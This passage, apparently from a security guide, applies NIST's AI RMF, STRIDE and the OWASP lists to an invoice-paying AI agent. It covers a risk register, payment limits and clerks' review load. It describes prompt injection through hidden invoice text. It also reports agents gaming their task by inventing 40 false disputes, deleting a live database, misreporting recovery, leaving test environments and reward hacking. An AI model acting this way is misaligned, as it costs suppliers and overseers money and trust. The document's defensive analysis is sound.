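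The 72 subcategories also contain no controls specific to agents and no mention of prompt injection, tool permissions or an agent's memory. The first design of the invoice agent, with its all-powerful service account and incomplete log, could therefore go through all four functions. The company would name an owner, describe the purpose, run a small test and have the finance director accept the remaining risk. Even with all eight documents in order, a hidden line of text could still redirect a supplier's payments.

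A careful tester would probably find that flaw under Measure 2.7, but would be relying on knowledge of such attacks that the subcategory doesn't supply.

### Comments to NIST and unfinished guidance

NIST (2026) asked the public in January how to secure AI agents. Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) summarise more than 80 substantive replies from March in *Securing AI Agent Systems*. The most common position, which Amazon and Microsoft shared, was that NIST should add material on agents to its existing frameworks instead of starting a new one. Commenters including Perplexity and the Frontier Model Forum argued for at least one layer of fixed rules outside the model. The invoice agent's gateway provides such a layer.

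Some replies addressed the missing numbers. Princeton researchers argued that critical infrastructure needs reliability of 99.9% to 99.999%, well above what current agents reach. For the invoice agent, 99.9% would mean about one wrong decision a month, and 99.999% about one every seven years. Paying invoices isn't critical infrastructure, so the company might accept the lower figure. Google called for benchmarks designed for agents. Anthropic and Microsoft both said that existing definitions of an incident don't fit an authorised agent that causes harm, as when the invoice agent pays the same invoice twice.

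Other replies went beyond attacks. According to its *All Governances Papers*, Apollo Research recommended faster work on tests for misaligned behaviour, where an agent pursues aims that its operator didn't give it. It also wanted methods to deal with evaluation awareness, where a model recognises that it is being tested and may behave differently as a result. If the invoice agent behaved differently during testing, a clean result from the 300 test invoices would be weaker evidence than the formula suggests.

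NIST has three relevant projects under way, and none had produced final guidance by early December 2026.

**Control overlays**, which adapt NIST's security controls, would come closest to filling the gap. NIST issued a concept paper in August 2025 and, in January 2026, an annotated outline for predictive AI, which forecasts or classifies instead of acting. Its project page of 20 October 2026 shows no draft for single agents. In the outline, NIST (2026) put agents in the fifth and last volume, IR 8605D, and planned to finish the series in 2027 if resources allowed. Public drafts of the first two volumes were due by the end of June 2026, but the October page doesn't mention them, so the schedule seems to have slipped.

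The outline gives some idea of what the agent volume may look like. Its sample controls include least privilege, measures to stop data leaving the system, and threat modelling by developers, which a company could do with STRIDE. It also assumes that the organisation already has NIST's "moderate" set of general security controls. A medium-sized company that has never worked with NIST's controls would have a lot to do before the overlay was useful.

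**The cybersecurity profile.** Megas, Cuthill and colleagues published the *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* in December 2025 as an initial preliminary draft, the stage before an initial public draft. It covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI, and follows NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework rather than the AI RMF. Comments closed on 30 January 2026, and NIST held three working sessions in April and May. NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* lists the current status as "Reviewing Comments".

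*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026), NIST's November classification of attacks, is an initial public draft still open for comment. It builds on an earlier NIST series, defines common terms for attacks and mitigations, and includes a new index of attacks on agents. The invoice agent's testers could already use the index to check whether their 300 attacks leave out a whole type, though entries may still change. They would need another basis for deciding how many attacks to run and how many successes are too many.

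### Is the framework too general?

A universal pass mark would be hard to defend. At the same 1% attack success rate, the first design loses an average of €4,800 a year and the redesign €360, while an agent that only sorts newsletters might lose almost nothing. A fixed list of attacks would also become outdated. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results against AgentDojo's standard attacks were reassuring, but new attacks soon showed that it was more vulnerable than those results suggested. Detailed rules can also favour particular companies. Wallsten and Oh Lam report a warning from ACT, an association of app developers, that guidance written with very large firms in mind could shut out small ones. They add that when NIST adopts a technical design, such as one for agent identities, the design's inventor may gain a lasting advantage.

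Flexibility also has drawbacks, mainly for companies without in-house experts. A bank can turn "evaluated and documented" into a serious testing programme, while a wholesaler with two people in IT may copy a template and believe that it has done the same. Wallsten and Oh Lam also note that voluntary standards seldom stay voluntary in effect, because courts, insurers and public buyers start to use them as a measure of reasonable care. After a large fraud, the wholesaler could have to argue about whether 20 test emails were enough, with nothing in the framework to settle it.

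The complaint is therefore fair about methods but weaker about thresholds. NIST could let each company decide how much loss it will tolerate and still require security test reports to state the number of different attacks, the attempts at each, whether the attackers adapted to the system, and the upper bound on the attack success rate when nothing succeeded. A small company could follow that without hiring a statistician. A buyer comparing two invoice agents would learn more from "no successes in 300 different attacks by testers who knew the rules" than from a statement that the vendor follows the AI RMF.

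## Combining the findings in one risk register

A risk register is a table of risks with their controls, owners and decisions. STRIDE and the OWASP lists supply the threats and weaknesses to enter in it, and the AI RMF requires the company to decide how much it can lose and who is accountable for the agent. The register needs both because the AI RMF gives testers no attacks to try, while STRIDE and the OWASP lists don't specify who may accept a risk.

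### The order of work

The company with the invoice agent works in six steps.

| Step | Who does it | What passes to the next step |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Set the purpose and the tolerable loss (Map) | Head of accounts and finance director | The agent's permitted tasks, and a limit of €1,000 a month in wrong payments |
| 2. Find threats in the diagram (STRIDE) | Security analyst and the agent's developer | Threats, each tied to a component |
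| 3. Check for omissions (both OWASP lists) | A second reviewer | A draft register with controls and owners |
| 4. Test the controls (Measure) | A tester who didn't build the agent | Results, with the number of attempts |
| 5. Decide on each risk (Manage) | Finance director | A release decision that expires after six months |
| 6. Monitor the agent (Measure and Manage) | Head of accounts and the person who reads the log | Changes and incidents, which send the team back to step 2 |

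The purpose comes first because a reviewer can't tell whether a permission is excessive without knowing the task. The tolerable loss has to be written down before there are any test results, or the director may adjust it to fit them.

STRIDE comes before the OWASP lists because the reviewer needs the diagram to see connections such as the nightly job that fills the contract index. An analyst who reads the lists first may also look only for their entries, though that is a guess. Checking the lists afterwards catches threats the analyst missed, as it would have caught prompt injection in Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues' case. Someone else should do this check, because people tend to think their own work is complete.

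Other guides use a different order. In *Framework Mapping and Comparison*, an unofficial guide to AI security, a fictional engineer starts with 30 entries from three OWASP lists, scores each for likelihood and impact, and turns to the AI RMF only later, to decide who owns each risk and how to measure it. This order is quick and suits a team with no diagram and two weeks until launch. But the engineer has to score impact before anyone has decided which losses the company can tolerate.

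An opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine, which matches frameworks to four standard threat-modelling questions, also puts the AI RMF last, under "Did we do a good enough job?" That is a reasonable place for Measure and Manage, but Map belongs at the start because the company defines "good enough" there.

### Turning findings into rows

The same event can appear in the findings under several names. The hidden line on the cleaning firm's invoice was elevation of privilege in the STRIDE analysis, prompt injection and excessive agency on the LLM list, and goal hijack on the agentic list. Copying all four names into the register would produce four rows for one email. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that the 2026 guidance emphasises how much the risks now overlap.

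The register has one row for each bad outcome that needs its own decision. The analyst merges two rows if the same control, test and owner would serve both. AWS's *OWASP Top 10 for Large Language Model Applications*, a page from its sample code for running AI systems, has a helpful rule that each risk is labeled with exactly one OWASP code and the closest NIST subcategory.

Codes from the LLM list also need a year. AWS uses the 2025 edition, where LLM06 is excessive agency, but in the 2026 edition LLM06 is unbounded consumption. The register below uses the 2026 codes.

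| No. | Component and risk | STRIDE | OWASP | AI RMF | Control | Test | Owner | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Supplier records: a hostile email redirects payments | E | LLM03 | Map 3.3 | Remove the tool for changing bank details | Request changes in the model's place | Head of IT | Avoid; clerks make all changes |
| 2 | Model: the agent pays a hostile invoice | E | LLM01 | Measure 2.7 | Payment limit and 30-day ceiling | 300 different hostile invoices | Head of accounts | Accept, with a lower limit for new suppliers |
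| 3 | Gateway: another program forges an approval | S | None | Map 3.5 | Verify login, amount and account | Forged and altered approvals | Head of IT | Fix before release |
| 4 | Log: nobody can trace a wrong change to its cause | R | None | Measure 2.8 | Save the context window at every step | Trace five payments a month | Log reader | Fix before release |
| 5 | Outgoing email: a supplier learns a competitor's price | I | LLM02 | Measure 2.7 | Search one supplier's contracts; use templates | 100 emails that try to extract a price | Head of accounts | Reduce, then accept the rest |
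| 6 | Memory: a false note causes repeated overpayments | T | ASI06 | Measure 2.4 | Have clerks confirm notes; delete after 90 days | Send false claims, then count later wrong payments | Head of accounts | Reduce, then accept the rest |
| 7 | Dashboard: a script on an invoice approves a payment | E | LLM10 | Measure 2.7 | Encode all text; block outside content | Scripts in every invoice field | Head of IT | Fix before release |
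| 8 | Mailbox: a flood of emails delays real invoices | D | LLM06 | Measure 2.7 | Limit each sender; pay urgent invoices by hand | Simulated flood | Head of IT | Accept a delay of two days |
| 9 | VAT service: a changed description leaks a contract | I | ASI04 | Manage 3.1 | Compare the description with a fingerprint | Altered description | Head of IT | Avoid for now; clerks check VAT numbers |
| 10 | Model: the agent misreads an honest invoice | None | LLM07 | Measure 2.5 | Send scans to clerks | 1,000 past invoices | Head of accounts | Accept €240 a month |

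Two of the subcategories are new here. Measure 2.8 concerns risks to transparency and accountability, and Manage 3.1 the monitoring of outside resources.

The cells marked "None" are the best argument for combining the frameworks, because the OWASP lists have no entry for rows 3 and 4, and STRIDE has no category for row 10.

Tests of the gateway either pass or fail, but the Infosecurity Magazine piece argues that a company can only have statistical assurance against prompt injection. Rows 2, 5, 6 and 10, which depend on the model, should therefore show how many attempts the testers made. *Framework Mapping and Comparison* includes a sample entry for prompt injection with a named owner and a monthly test of 50 attacks. If all 50 attacks failed, the true success rate could still be nearly 6%, by the same reasoning that gave the 1% bound for 300 attacks. The sample entry also has no loss estimate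 and no decision, so a director couldn't tell from it whether 6% was acceptable.

The finance director has to add up the rows as well as read them, because five risks of €250 a month are each within the €1,000 limit but together exceed it. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a NIST draft from October, recommends using registers like this one as input to a risk profile for the whole enterprise. The directors could then compare the agent's risks with those of, say, a warehouse fire, as long as both are expressed in money.

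### Where the frameworks agree

STRIDE and the OWASP lists agree most clearly on least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the rights its task requires. For the invoice agent, the analyst considering elevation of privilege asked what a stranger could do through the agent, and the reviewer considering excessive agency asked which tools no task required. Both concluded that the tool for bank details should be removed. The AI RMF supports this only indirectly, through the limits on the agent's purpose in Map 3.3.

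The STRIDE analysis and the OWASP list also both support checks outside the model. In OWASP's announcement of the 2026 list, Wilson calls for "enforceable controls around what these systems can access, decide and do". The STRIDE analyst reached the same conclusion by moving the trust boundary in front of the gateway. Under the AI RMF, however, a company could choose a gateway, a filter or a written rule for staff, and document any of them equally well.

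Each framework contributes something on human approval that the others lack. OWASP recommends that a person approve high-impact actions, and Map 3.5 in the NIST framework calls for the company to define how that oversight works. Under spoofing in STRIDE, the analyst found that any program on the network could forge the clerk's click, and neither measure would have helped with the 200 largest invoices a month while that was possible.

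The AI RMF is the main source on incident readiness, with subcategories that cover shutting the system down, recovering and telling the people affected. OWASP adds rate limits, and STRIDE's repudiation questions identify the evidence an investigator will need.

The frameworks appear to agree on records partly because they use similar words for different things. Under STRIDE's repudiation category, a record is evidence of a particular action, such as the text that led to a changed account number. In the AI RMF, documentation mostly means policies, decisions and test results. A company could have every document the AI RMF mentions and still be unable to show which email caused a wrong payment.

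"Trust" is even more misleading. A trust boundary marks where one part of a system shouldn't rely on another. NIST's "trustworthy AI" has qualities such as reliability, fairness and privacy. In the agentic list's ASI09, trust is the clerk's willingness to believe the agent, and the risk is that the clerk believes it too readily. A table that matched these three by keyword would link almost unrelated ideas.

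### What a published mapping proves

Several organisations publish tables that link the frameworks' entries. OWASP's 2025 list had links under every entry. The 2026 edition collects them in its appendix and, according to Invicti, cites the exact version of each outside framework. That keeps the references stable, but NIST is revising the AI RMF, so somebody will have to recheck the AI RMF column when the new version appears.

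OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk*, published on 1 September 2026, is much larger. It links 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks, sometimes listing several controls from one framework for a single vulnerability. OWASP also offers a two-way mapping between the agentic list and AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents.

A link in such a table may show only that two concepts are related, which is how *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan, 2024) defines a crosswalk. Readers still have to read both documents to learn whether the concepts are equivalent, whether one helps to achieve the other or whether they merely overlap. The table only saves them the time of finding the right paragraphs.

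Scarfone and colleagues describe richer mappings, in which one item supports another by being an example of how to achieve it, an integral part of it, or a prerequisite for it. In the register, removing the bank tool is an example of how to keep the agent within its purpose (Map 3.3), since the company could also have restricted the account. Saving the context windows is integral to tracing a wrong payment, because nobody can trace it without the text. Security tests are a prerequisite for the release decision. With these distinctions, the company would know which controls it can replace. Scarfone and colleagues also advise recording only the strongest direct relationships, because a mapping full of weak ones loses its value.

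Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) NIST AT 100-1* (2026) gives a type and a strength for its links between the AI RMF and a general catalogue of controls. For example, an earlier mapping in the same series, *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) NIST AI 600-1* (2025), pairs Govern 1.1, which covers understanding, managing and documenting legal requirements for AI, with a control for identifying and implementing the relevant legal controls. It labels the relationship "intersects with", at a strength of 5. This is more useful than a bare link, but it describes how the two texts relate and doesn't show whether a company has done what either one requires.

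Some published mappings contain mistakes. *Framework Mapping and Comparison* labels Map 1.5 "Deployment environment", although that subcategory concerns risk tolerance. It also treats Measure 2.6, which concerns safety, as a privacy measure and gives ASI09 the wrong name. AWS's page pairs misinformation with fairness evaluations under Measure 2.11, but those evaluations wouldn't reveal that the invoice agent had read €4,000 as €4,600.

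NIST keeps a public list of crosswalks to the AI RMF, and its staff check that each one reflects the framework accurately. According to NIST's *Crosswalk Documents*, listing a crosswalk does not imply endorsement or mean that either of the two mapped documents fully covers the other. In June 2026, the list had no crosswalk to STRIDE or OWASP's lists.

A mapping can be correct even when the system is unsafe. For example, a table that links prompt injection to Measure 2.7 applies equally to the invoice agent's unsafe first design and to the redesign. To find out whether the company controls the risk, an auditor has to look at the test results.

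### Choosing the payment limit

The hardest decision in the register is the payment limit in row 2. Suppose that 1% of the 60 hostile invoices a year succeed and that the company loses a full payment at the limit each time. This could happen if a fake supplier got onto the company's records, billed for work nobody did and disappeared. The earlier estimate of €360 a year was less pessimistic because it assumed overpayments of €600 to genuine suppliers.

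The expected loss is 60 × 0.01 × €5,000, or €3,000 a year. A limit of €1,000 would reduce this to €600 a year, but clerks would spend 20 more hours a month approving up to 400 extra payments.

The extra approvals would take 240 hours of clerks' time a year, which would cost €9,600 at €40 an hour, and would avoid €2,400 of losses. The lower limit would pay for itself only if more than 4% of hostile invoices succeeded.

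On these averages, the company should keep the €5,000 limit. But no actual year would cost the average of €3,000. If the invoices succeed or fail independently, there is a 55% chance of a year with no loss, a 33% chance of a single €5,000 loss, and a 12% chance of two or more losses, totalling at least €10,000.

The average also depends on assumptions that an attacker can upset. The 1% covers only attacks like those the company tested. A fraudster who finds an invoice that works will send it again, so five successes could arrive in one month and cost €25,000. Fraudsters would adapt to a lower limit, and if they sent five times as many invoices for €1,000 each, the expected loss would return to €3,000. The calculation also assumes that clerks catch every hostile invoice they see.

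The company's stated tolerance was €1,000 a month in wrong payments, which could be an average or a maximum for any single month. The €5,000 limit is acceptable if the tolerance is an average, because hostile invoices account for €250 a month and misread ones for €240, a total of €490. It is too high if the tolerance is a monthly maximum, since one successful hostile invoice would cost five times the permitted amount. A €1,000 limit would just meet that maximum in a month with one successful hostile invoice and no other errors.

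The same figures support opposite decisions, and more analysis with STRIDE or the OWASP lists wouldn't change that. A company with little cash may sensibly pay €9,600 a year to avoid a sudden loss of €10,000, while a larger one would be wasting its clerks' time. The finance director has to choose a meaning and write it into the statement of purpose and limits.

If the director chooses the average but still dislikes the idea of losing €5,000 to a sham supplier, the company can apply the €1,000 limit only to suppliers that have been on its records for less than a year. Most sham suppliers will face this lower limit because they are new. If suppliers in this group send 40 of the 400 invoices between €1,000 and €5,000, clerks will spend two more hours a month on them. The register records this choice in row 2.

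### Controls that conflict

The lower limit for new suppliers means they wait longer to be paid. Many will be small firms, and some will be foreign firms that the agent already queries more often. This fraud control therefore conflicts with the fairness check under Measure 2.11. The company can reduce the conflict by having clerks take new suppliers' invoices first and comparing their waiting times with everyone else's each month.

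Logs cause a more serious conflict because row 4's control stores contract prices and bank details, which adds to the problem in row 5. Masking the account numbers hides them from curious technicians, but it also removes the detail at issue in a dispute about a changed account.

One solution is to divide the log. The company keeps the record of tool calls for as long as it keeps its accounts. It keeps the full context windows in an encrypted store that opens only when the log reader and the head of accounts act together. The software replaces each account number with a code computed from the number and a secret key. Technicians without the key see only the code, but an investigator who has it can check whether a particular number appeared in the text.

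The company also has to decide how long to keep the text, and six months is a better choice than 30 days. Deleting it after 30 days would limit what a thief could steal, but a false note can stay in the agent's memory for 90 days, and a supplier may take another two months to complain about a payment. Keeping the text for six months means storing some sensitive text for longer than anyone needs it, and the finance director should explicitly accept that risk in row 4.

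OWASP's ranking can also conflict with the company's own figures. Prompt injection is first on the LLM list and misinformation seventh. In the register, however, misreading honest invoices still costs €240 a month after clerks take over the scans. Typical attacks cost €30 a month, rising to €250 only under the harsh assumption about sham suppliers.

The company should order its work by its own expected and largest losses. OWASP's ranking is still a useful check on that order, particularly where both practitioners' views and recorded incidents support it. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the two correspond closely for sensitive information disclosure, so a company that puts that risk at the bottom of its register should write down why.

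### Signs that the combination has failed

A register can have an entry in every cell and still be useless. *Framework Mapping and Comparison* warns against mapping risks without testing the controls and against splitting a risk between several owners. For the invoice agent, these signs would be worth looking for:

- **One attack fills several rows.** The expected loss then includes it more than once.
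- **The owner is a department.** After a wrong payment, "IT and accounts" means that each waits for the other.
- **The test is a document.** The cell contains "see security policy", or a result from before the provider changed the model.
- **Every decision is "mitigate".** Nobody has accepted, avoided or transferred anything, which probably means that nobody with authority has read the table.
- **The rows match the OWASP lists exactly.** The team has copied the entries and never used the diagram, so faults such as the forged approval are missing.
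- **Daily practice differs from the register.** Someone has raised the payment limit to €10,000 during a busy month and not told the finance director.

The company can quickly check the register by choosing three rows at random and asking each owner to show the latest test result and repeat one of the attempts. If an owner first has to find out what the control is, the company should treat the risk as uncontrolled until the control passes its test.

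## Risks that all three frameworks handle poorly

The team filled the register by working through the frameworks, so every row has a code from at least one of them. This method makes four problems easy to miss. The agent may break a limit without anyone telling it to, or cause a loss through several steps that are each permitted. Clerks may get so many payments to approve that they stop reading them. The agent's behaviour may also change after the review while its diagram stays the same.

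### Limits the agent breaks on its own

On the 28th, a clerk asks the invoice agent to make sure that no invoices are overdue at the end of the month. Forty overdue invoices have no matching contract, so the agent can't propose payments for them. Nobody has disputed these invoices, but the agent records all 40 as "disputed", which takes them off the overdue list. The clerk sees an empty list, and the suppliers are still waiting to be paid.

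This is an uninstructed action, because neither the clerk nor an attacker told the agent to invent disputes. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) defines a "control incident" as an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise an operator's policies, controls or security measures. These must define the agent's task or ensure human oversight, but they may be implicit. The company's statement of purpose bars the agent from settling disputes and doesn't mention opening them, so the 40 false entries break at most an implicit rule. An explicit rule that only clerks may open disputes would make the violation clear.

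A footnote excludes from control incidents any action that results from prompt injection or a deliberate backdoor in the model, because an adversary gave the instruction. If a hidden line in an email had told the agent to mark a competitor's invoices as disputed, the harm would be much the same, but it would be an attack. An investigator needs the saved context windows to tell the two apart. Another footnote explains that an AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a system or its data is the target of a cybersecurity incident. The examples include unauthorised financial transactions, so the definition clearly covers an agent that pays invoices.

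The guidance is voluntary and mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though it "may also apply" to companies that deploy them. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026) notes that the guidance focuses particularly on models before release and models with reduced safeguards. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) describes it as the government's most detailed guidance on securing sandboxes, the isolated environments in which developers test models. The last column of the table adapts the guidance's ten practices to the invoice agent.

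| Stage | Practices | For the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. readiness of staff and organisation | Narrow permissions, a severity scale and a yearly drill |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity; 4. checking and securing the monitors | A weekly count of new disputes; a planted false dispute to see whether anyone notices |
| Respond | 5. Evidence; 6. containment and shutdown | Saved context windows; a stop button that also holds scheduled payments |
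| Recover | 7. Stronger containment before a restart | A test in which the gateway refuses the same action |
| Report | 8. Affected parties; 9. government; 10. the public | A call to each supplier; the other two will rarely matter for a late payment |

The guidance also defines a near-miss as an event that could foreseeably have led to a control incident. If the gateway refuses a call and the context window contains no hostile text, the agent may have tried to get around a rule, and the log reader should record the refusal as a near-miss.

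### What the frameworks offer against uninstructed actions

An analyst using STRIDE who imagines an attacker in the model's place will find the agent's dangerous powers, whatever reason the agent might have for using them. But the analyst may never think of 40 false disputes, because an attacker who wants money would not gain from them. The OWASP entry on excessive agency has the same strength and limitation.

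The closest entry is ASI10, "rogue agents", but two security vendors summarise it differently. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* describes compromised or malicious agents that act as insider threats. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI10* also includes agents that game the metrics they are judged by, such as a cost-cutting agent that deletes a live system's backups. Only PointGuard AI's reading covers the false disputes. Under Manage 2.4 in the AI RMF, the company needs a way to switch off an agent whose results don't fit its purpose, but it can't act until someone notices those results.

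### How often agents do this

Developers train many models by reinforcement learning, which rewards good results. NIST explains that a poorly designed training task can lead a model to unintended solutions that still earn a high reward, which researchers call reward hacking. A model that has learned to do this may try to empty the overdue list without resolving the items on it.

The best-known business case is from July 2025, when a coding agent from Replit deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives during a freeze that was supposed to prevent any changes (Fortune, 2025). Jason Lemkin, who founded a community for software companies, was testing the agent. It then wrote that he couldn't restore the data, which was wrong. It also wrote that it had panicked, but a model's account of its own reasons is poor evidence of why it acted.

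Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced automatic separation of test and live databases, better recovery and a planning-only mode for the agent. Separate databases protect the data even if the agent ignores an instruction. For the invoice agent, a payment freeze should likewise be a switch in the gateway rather than an instruction in the chat. Not everyone has adopted such controls. In October 2026, an agent with access to a production server reportedly erased a finished season of a TV show, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*.

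In the summer of 2026, several developers disclosed that models had left their test environments or entered other organisations' systems. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) names models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI. In several cases, the agent was pursuing its assigned task and found an unintended opening, such as a working internet connection. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* describes a British evaluation that also found agents taking unauthorised actions online. Most of these were tests of hacking skills, so they are weak evidence of how often an agent in an accounts department would break a rule.

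Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* uses tasks closer to office work. It gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. In early December 2026, the average rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) lists other models' rates, which go up to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

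The differences between the best and worst models are large enough to matter when choosing one, though the estimates are rough. The estimate for Claude Opus 5.5 is 4.1%, with a 95% range of 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan also sells private tests to developers. Above all, the company can't multiply 0.8% by 1,200 invoices and expect ten false entries a month, because the scenarios are designed to reveal cheating and most invoices give an agent no reason to cheat.

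User reports suggest that most agent misbehaviour does little harm. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* is a collection of 3,607 public complaints about agents, which a language model sorted and nobody verified. About 79% involved negligible or minor harm, and 121 involved severe harm. People seldom post about agents that behave well, so the collection can't show how often agents misbehave.

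### Instructions and enforced limits

Telling the agent not to cheat helps somewhat. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions and checked all 1,518 records individually. The cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5% under the strictest wording, which listed the forbidden methods and threatened automatic failure. Eight models still passed tasks by cheating. Four cheated more often under some of the warnings, and some cheating moved from web searches to probing the test's infrastructure.

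Changing the environment can work better. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, simple hardening of the environment reduced exploits by 5.7 percentage points (87.7% in relative terms), which implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%, without lowering the agents' task success. The tasks and models differed from Kouremetis's, so the results can't be compared directly, but this one is consistent with the case for the gateway.

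Models that almost never cheated on the benchmark's standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions. The company should therefore test the invoice agent on work it can't finish honestly, such as an invoice without a contract, a deadline that has already passed, or a large payment when every clerk is on holiday. The agent should stop and report the problem. If it does so in all 100 different test cases, its true rate of working around such problems could still be about 3%.

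Enforced limits won't catch misuse of a permitted call. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that developers quickly tightened containment after the summer's incidents but that the ability to detect a loss of control lags behind. The company would need to monitor the invoice agent's results as well as its refused calls. If new disputes jump from 15 a month to 55, someone should phone a few suppliers.

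### Permitted steps that add up to a loss

In the first design, a fraudulent email could make the agent change the cleaning firm's account number. Three days later, the firm's genuine invoice for €9,000 arrives. A clerk checks it against the contract, finds it correct and approves it, and the gateway sends the money to the fraudster's account.

Each check returned the correct result, but none covered whether anyone had confirmed the account number since it last changed. On Monday, the call was correctly formed and the service account was authorized to make the change. On Thursday, the invoice was genuine, the price was correct and a real clerk had approved it.

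The STRIDE-per-element method can miss harmful sequences of permitted actions because the analyst examines one part of the diagram at a time. The OWASP agentic list does better, since ASI02 includes using permitted tools in a harmful order, but a reviewer still has to work out which orders are harmful in this company. Under the AI RMF, the company could document its tests properly without testing for such sequences. Harmful sequences can also occur without fraud. Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, an engineer at a hearing-technology company, told TechTarget that an agent can make one wrong decision and then make things worse with further actions based on it.

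The redesign took away the agent's tool for changing bank details, but clerks still make about ten such changes a month, and a fraudster can deceive a clerk too. The redesign's 30-day rule doesn't solve this either, because it only sends a payment to a clerk, and Thursday's clerk would see nothing wrong with the invoice. The gateway needs a rule that connects the two days. It can keep a status for each supplier's account, either "confirmed" or "unconfirmed":

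- Any change to the account number, whoever makes it, sets the status to "unconfirmed".
- A clerk who didn't enter the change telephones the supplier, using a number that was on record before the change. If the supplier confirms the account, the clerk sets the status to "confirmed".
- The gateway releases a payment only to a confirmed account. Approving an invoice doesn't change the status.

On Thursday the account is still unconfirmed, so the €9,000 is not transferred. The gateway again checks a single call, but that check includes the account's status, which reflects the relevant history. A second clerk's call for each of the ten changes would take 15 minutes, adding two and a half hours a month.

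Some harmful sequences involve no fraudster. Suppose the cleaning firm sends a €4,000 invoice with the wrong contract number. The agent asks for a correction, the firm sends a corrected invoice with a new invoice number, and the agent pays it. A week later a clerk goes through the old queries, remembers that the firm did the work and approves the original. The duplicate check misses it because the invoice numbers differ, so the firm is paid twice. To prevent this, the finance system should link a corrected invoice to the original, and the gateway should refuse to pay either one if it has already paid the other.

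Nobody can review every possible sequence of calls. If the agent could make six kinds of call, there would be 6⁵, or 7,776, possible sequences of five calls. The team can more easily start with rules that must always hold, such as paying for each job only once and only into confirmed accounts, and then work out what information the gateway needs to enforce them. A history of one session isn't enough, since the change and the payment may be weeks apart.

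These rules catch only losses that somebody has thought of. They also make the gateway more complicated, so it is more likely to contain errors. A tester should try perhaps 20 harmful sequences from beginning to end, including some in which a clerk performs one step.

### When clerks have too much to approve

Clerks approved 200 payments a month in the first design and 300 after the redesign. Sending scans to clerks adds up to 120 decisions a month, the lower limit for new suppliers adds 40, and the agent's proposed notes add 60, for a total of up to 520. If business grows by 15%, clerks will face about 600 a month, three times as many as at the start. Each addition was sensible, but the team made them one risk at a time.

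At three minutes each, 600 decisions take 30 hours a month, but the redesign allowed for only 15. Unless the clerks get more time, they have 90 seconds for each decision.

Both OWASP lists and the AI RMF recommend human approval, which is partly why the number of approvals grows. ASI09 covers approvals that go wrong, but Palo Alto Networks' summary attributes them to an attacker's use of deception, emotional manipulation or fake explanations. OWASP's longer guide to agent threats includes overwhelming the human reviewers, but again mainly as a form of attack. A clerk on the 28th payment of the day can miss something without any attacker being involved. Map 3.5 of the AI RMF has the company define its oversight, but "a clerk approves each large payment" remains true whether there are 200 decisions or 600. STRIDE doesn't cover the clerk's attention.

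People generally miss more faults when faults are rare, so a clerk who reviews mostly correct payments may miss the few that are wrong. Microsoft's red-team results on human approval came from skilled attackers, so they don't measure how quickly an ordinary clerk's attention falls as the workload grows.

Two recent experiments show that a review may achieve little even when the reviewer isn't tired, although neither measured human reviewers. In one of them, Kouremetis's tests, the models passed an average of 41.5% of the tasks under an automatic check that looks only at the answer. An audit of each run's steps found that they had solved only 26.1% without cheating. A clerk who sees a correct total and a matching price is in much the same position as the automatic check, judging the result without seeing the steps behind it.

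Rejecting bad work may also not be enough. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When the record showed that an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat, 34% of the agents cheated anyway. So if a clerk rejects a false dispute and the agent keeps a note of it, the agent may learn the trick from the note. Deleting the example would be safer than labeling it "rejected".

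Having clerks review more payments may not catch more errors. Suppose the 200 riskiest payments each month contain ten errors and the next 400 contain eight. Clerks who review only the 200 and catch 90% of the errors find nine. If they review all 600 and their catch rate falls to 50%, they still find nine but make three times as many decisions. They also find only five of the ten errors among the riskiest payments, down from nine. These rates are illustrative, and the company has to measure its own.

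The monthly test with ten planted errors can serve as an alarm if the company sets a threshold in advance, such as acting whenever clerks catch six or fewer. Clerks whose true catch rate is 90% would then set off a false alarm in about 1% of months, while a fall to 50% would trigger the alarm in about 83% of months. A decline to 80% would usually go unnoticed for months, so the company should also check each quarter's total.

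The company also needs to limit the number of decisions clerks make. If they have 15 hours a month, they can review 300 payments properly, and the rest should wait until the head of accounts finds more time or removes some of the work. Another 15 hours would cost €600 a month at €40 an hour. The agent could also stop keeping free-text notes, which would save at least 60 decisions and remove most of the risk of false memories. Clerks should not clear the backlog by approving payments faster, though that will be the easiest option on a busy Friday.

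### Changes the diagram doesn't show

A data flow diagram stays the same when the provider replaces the hosted model, a tool gets a new description, or the memory fills with new notes.

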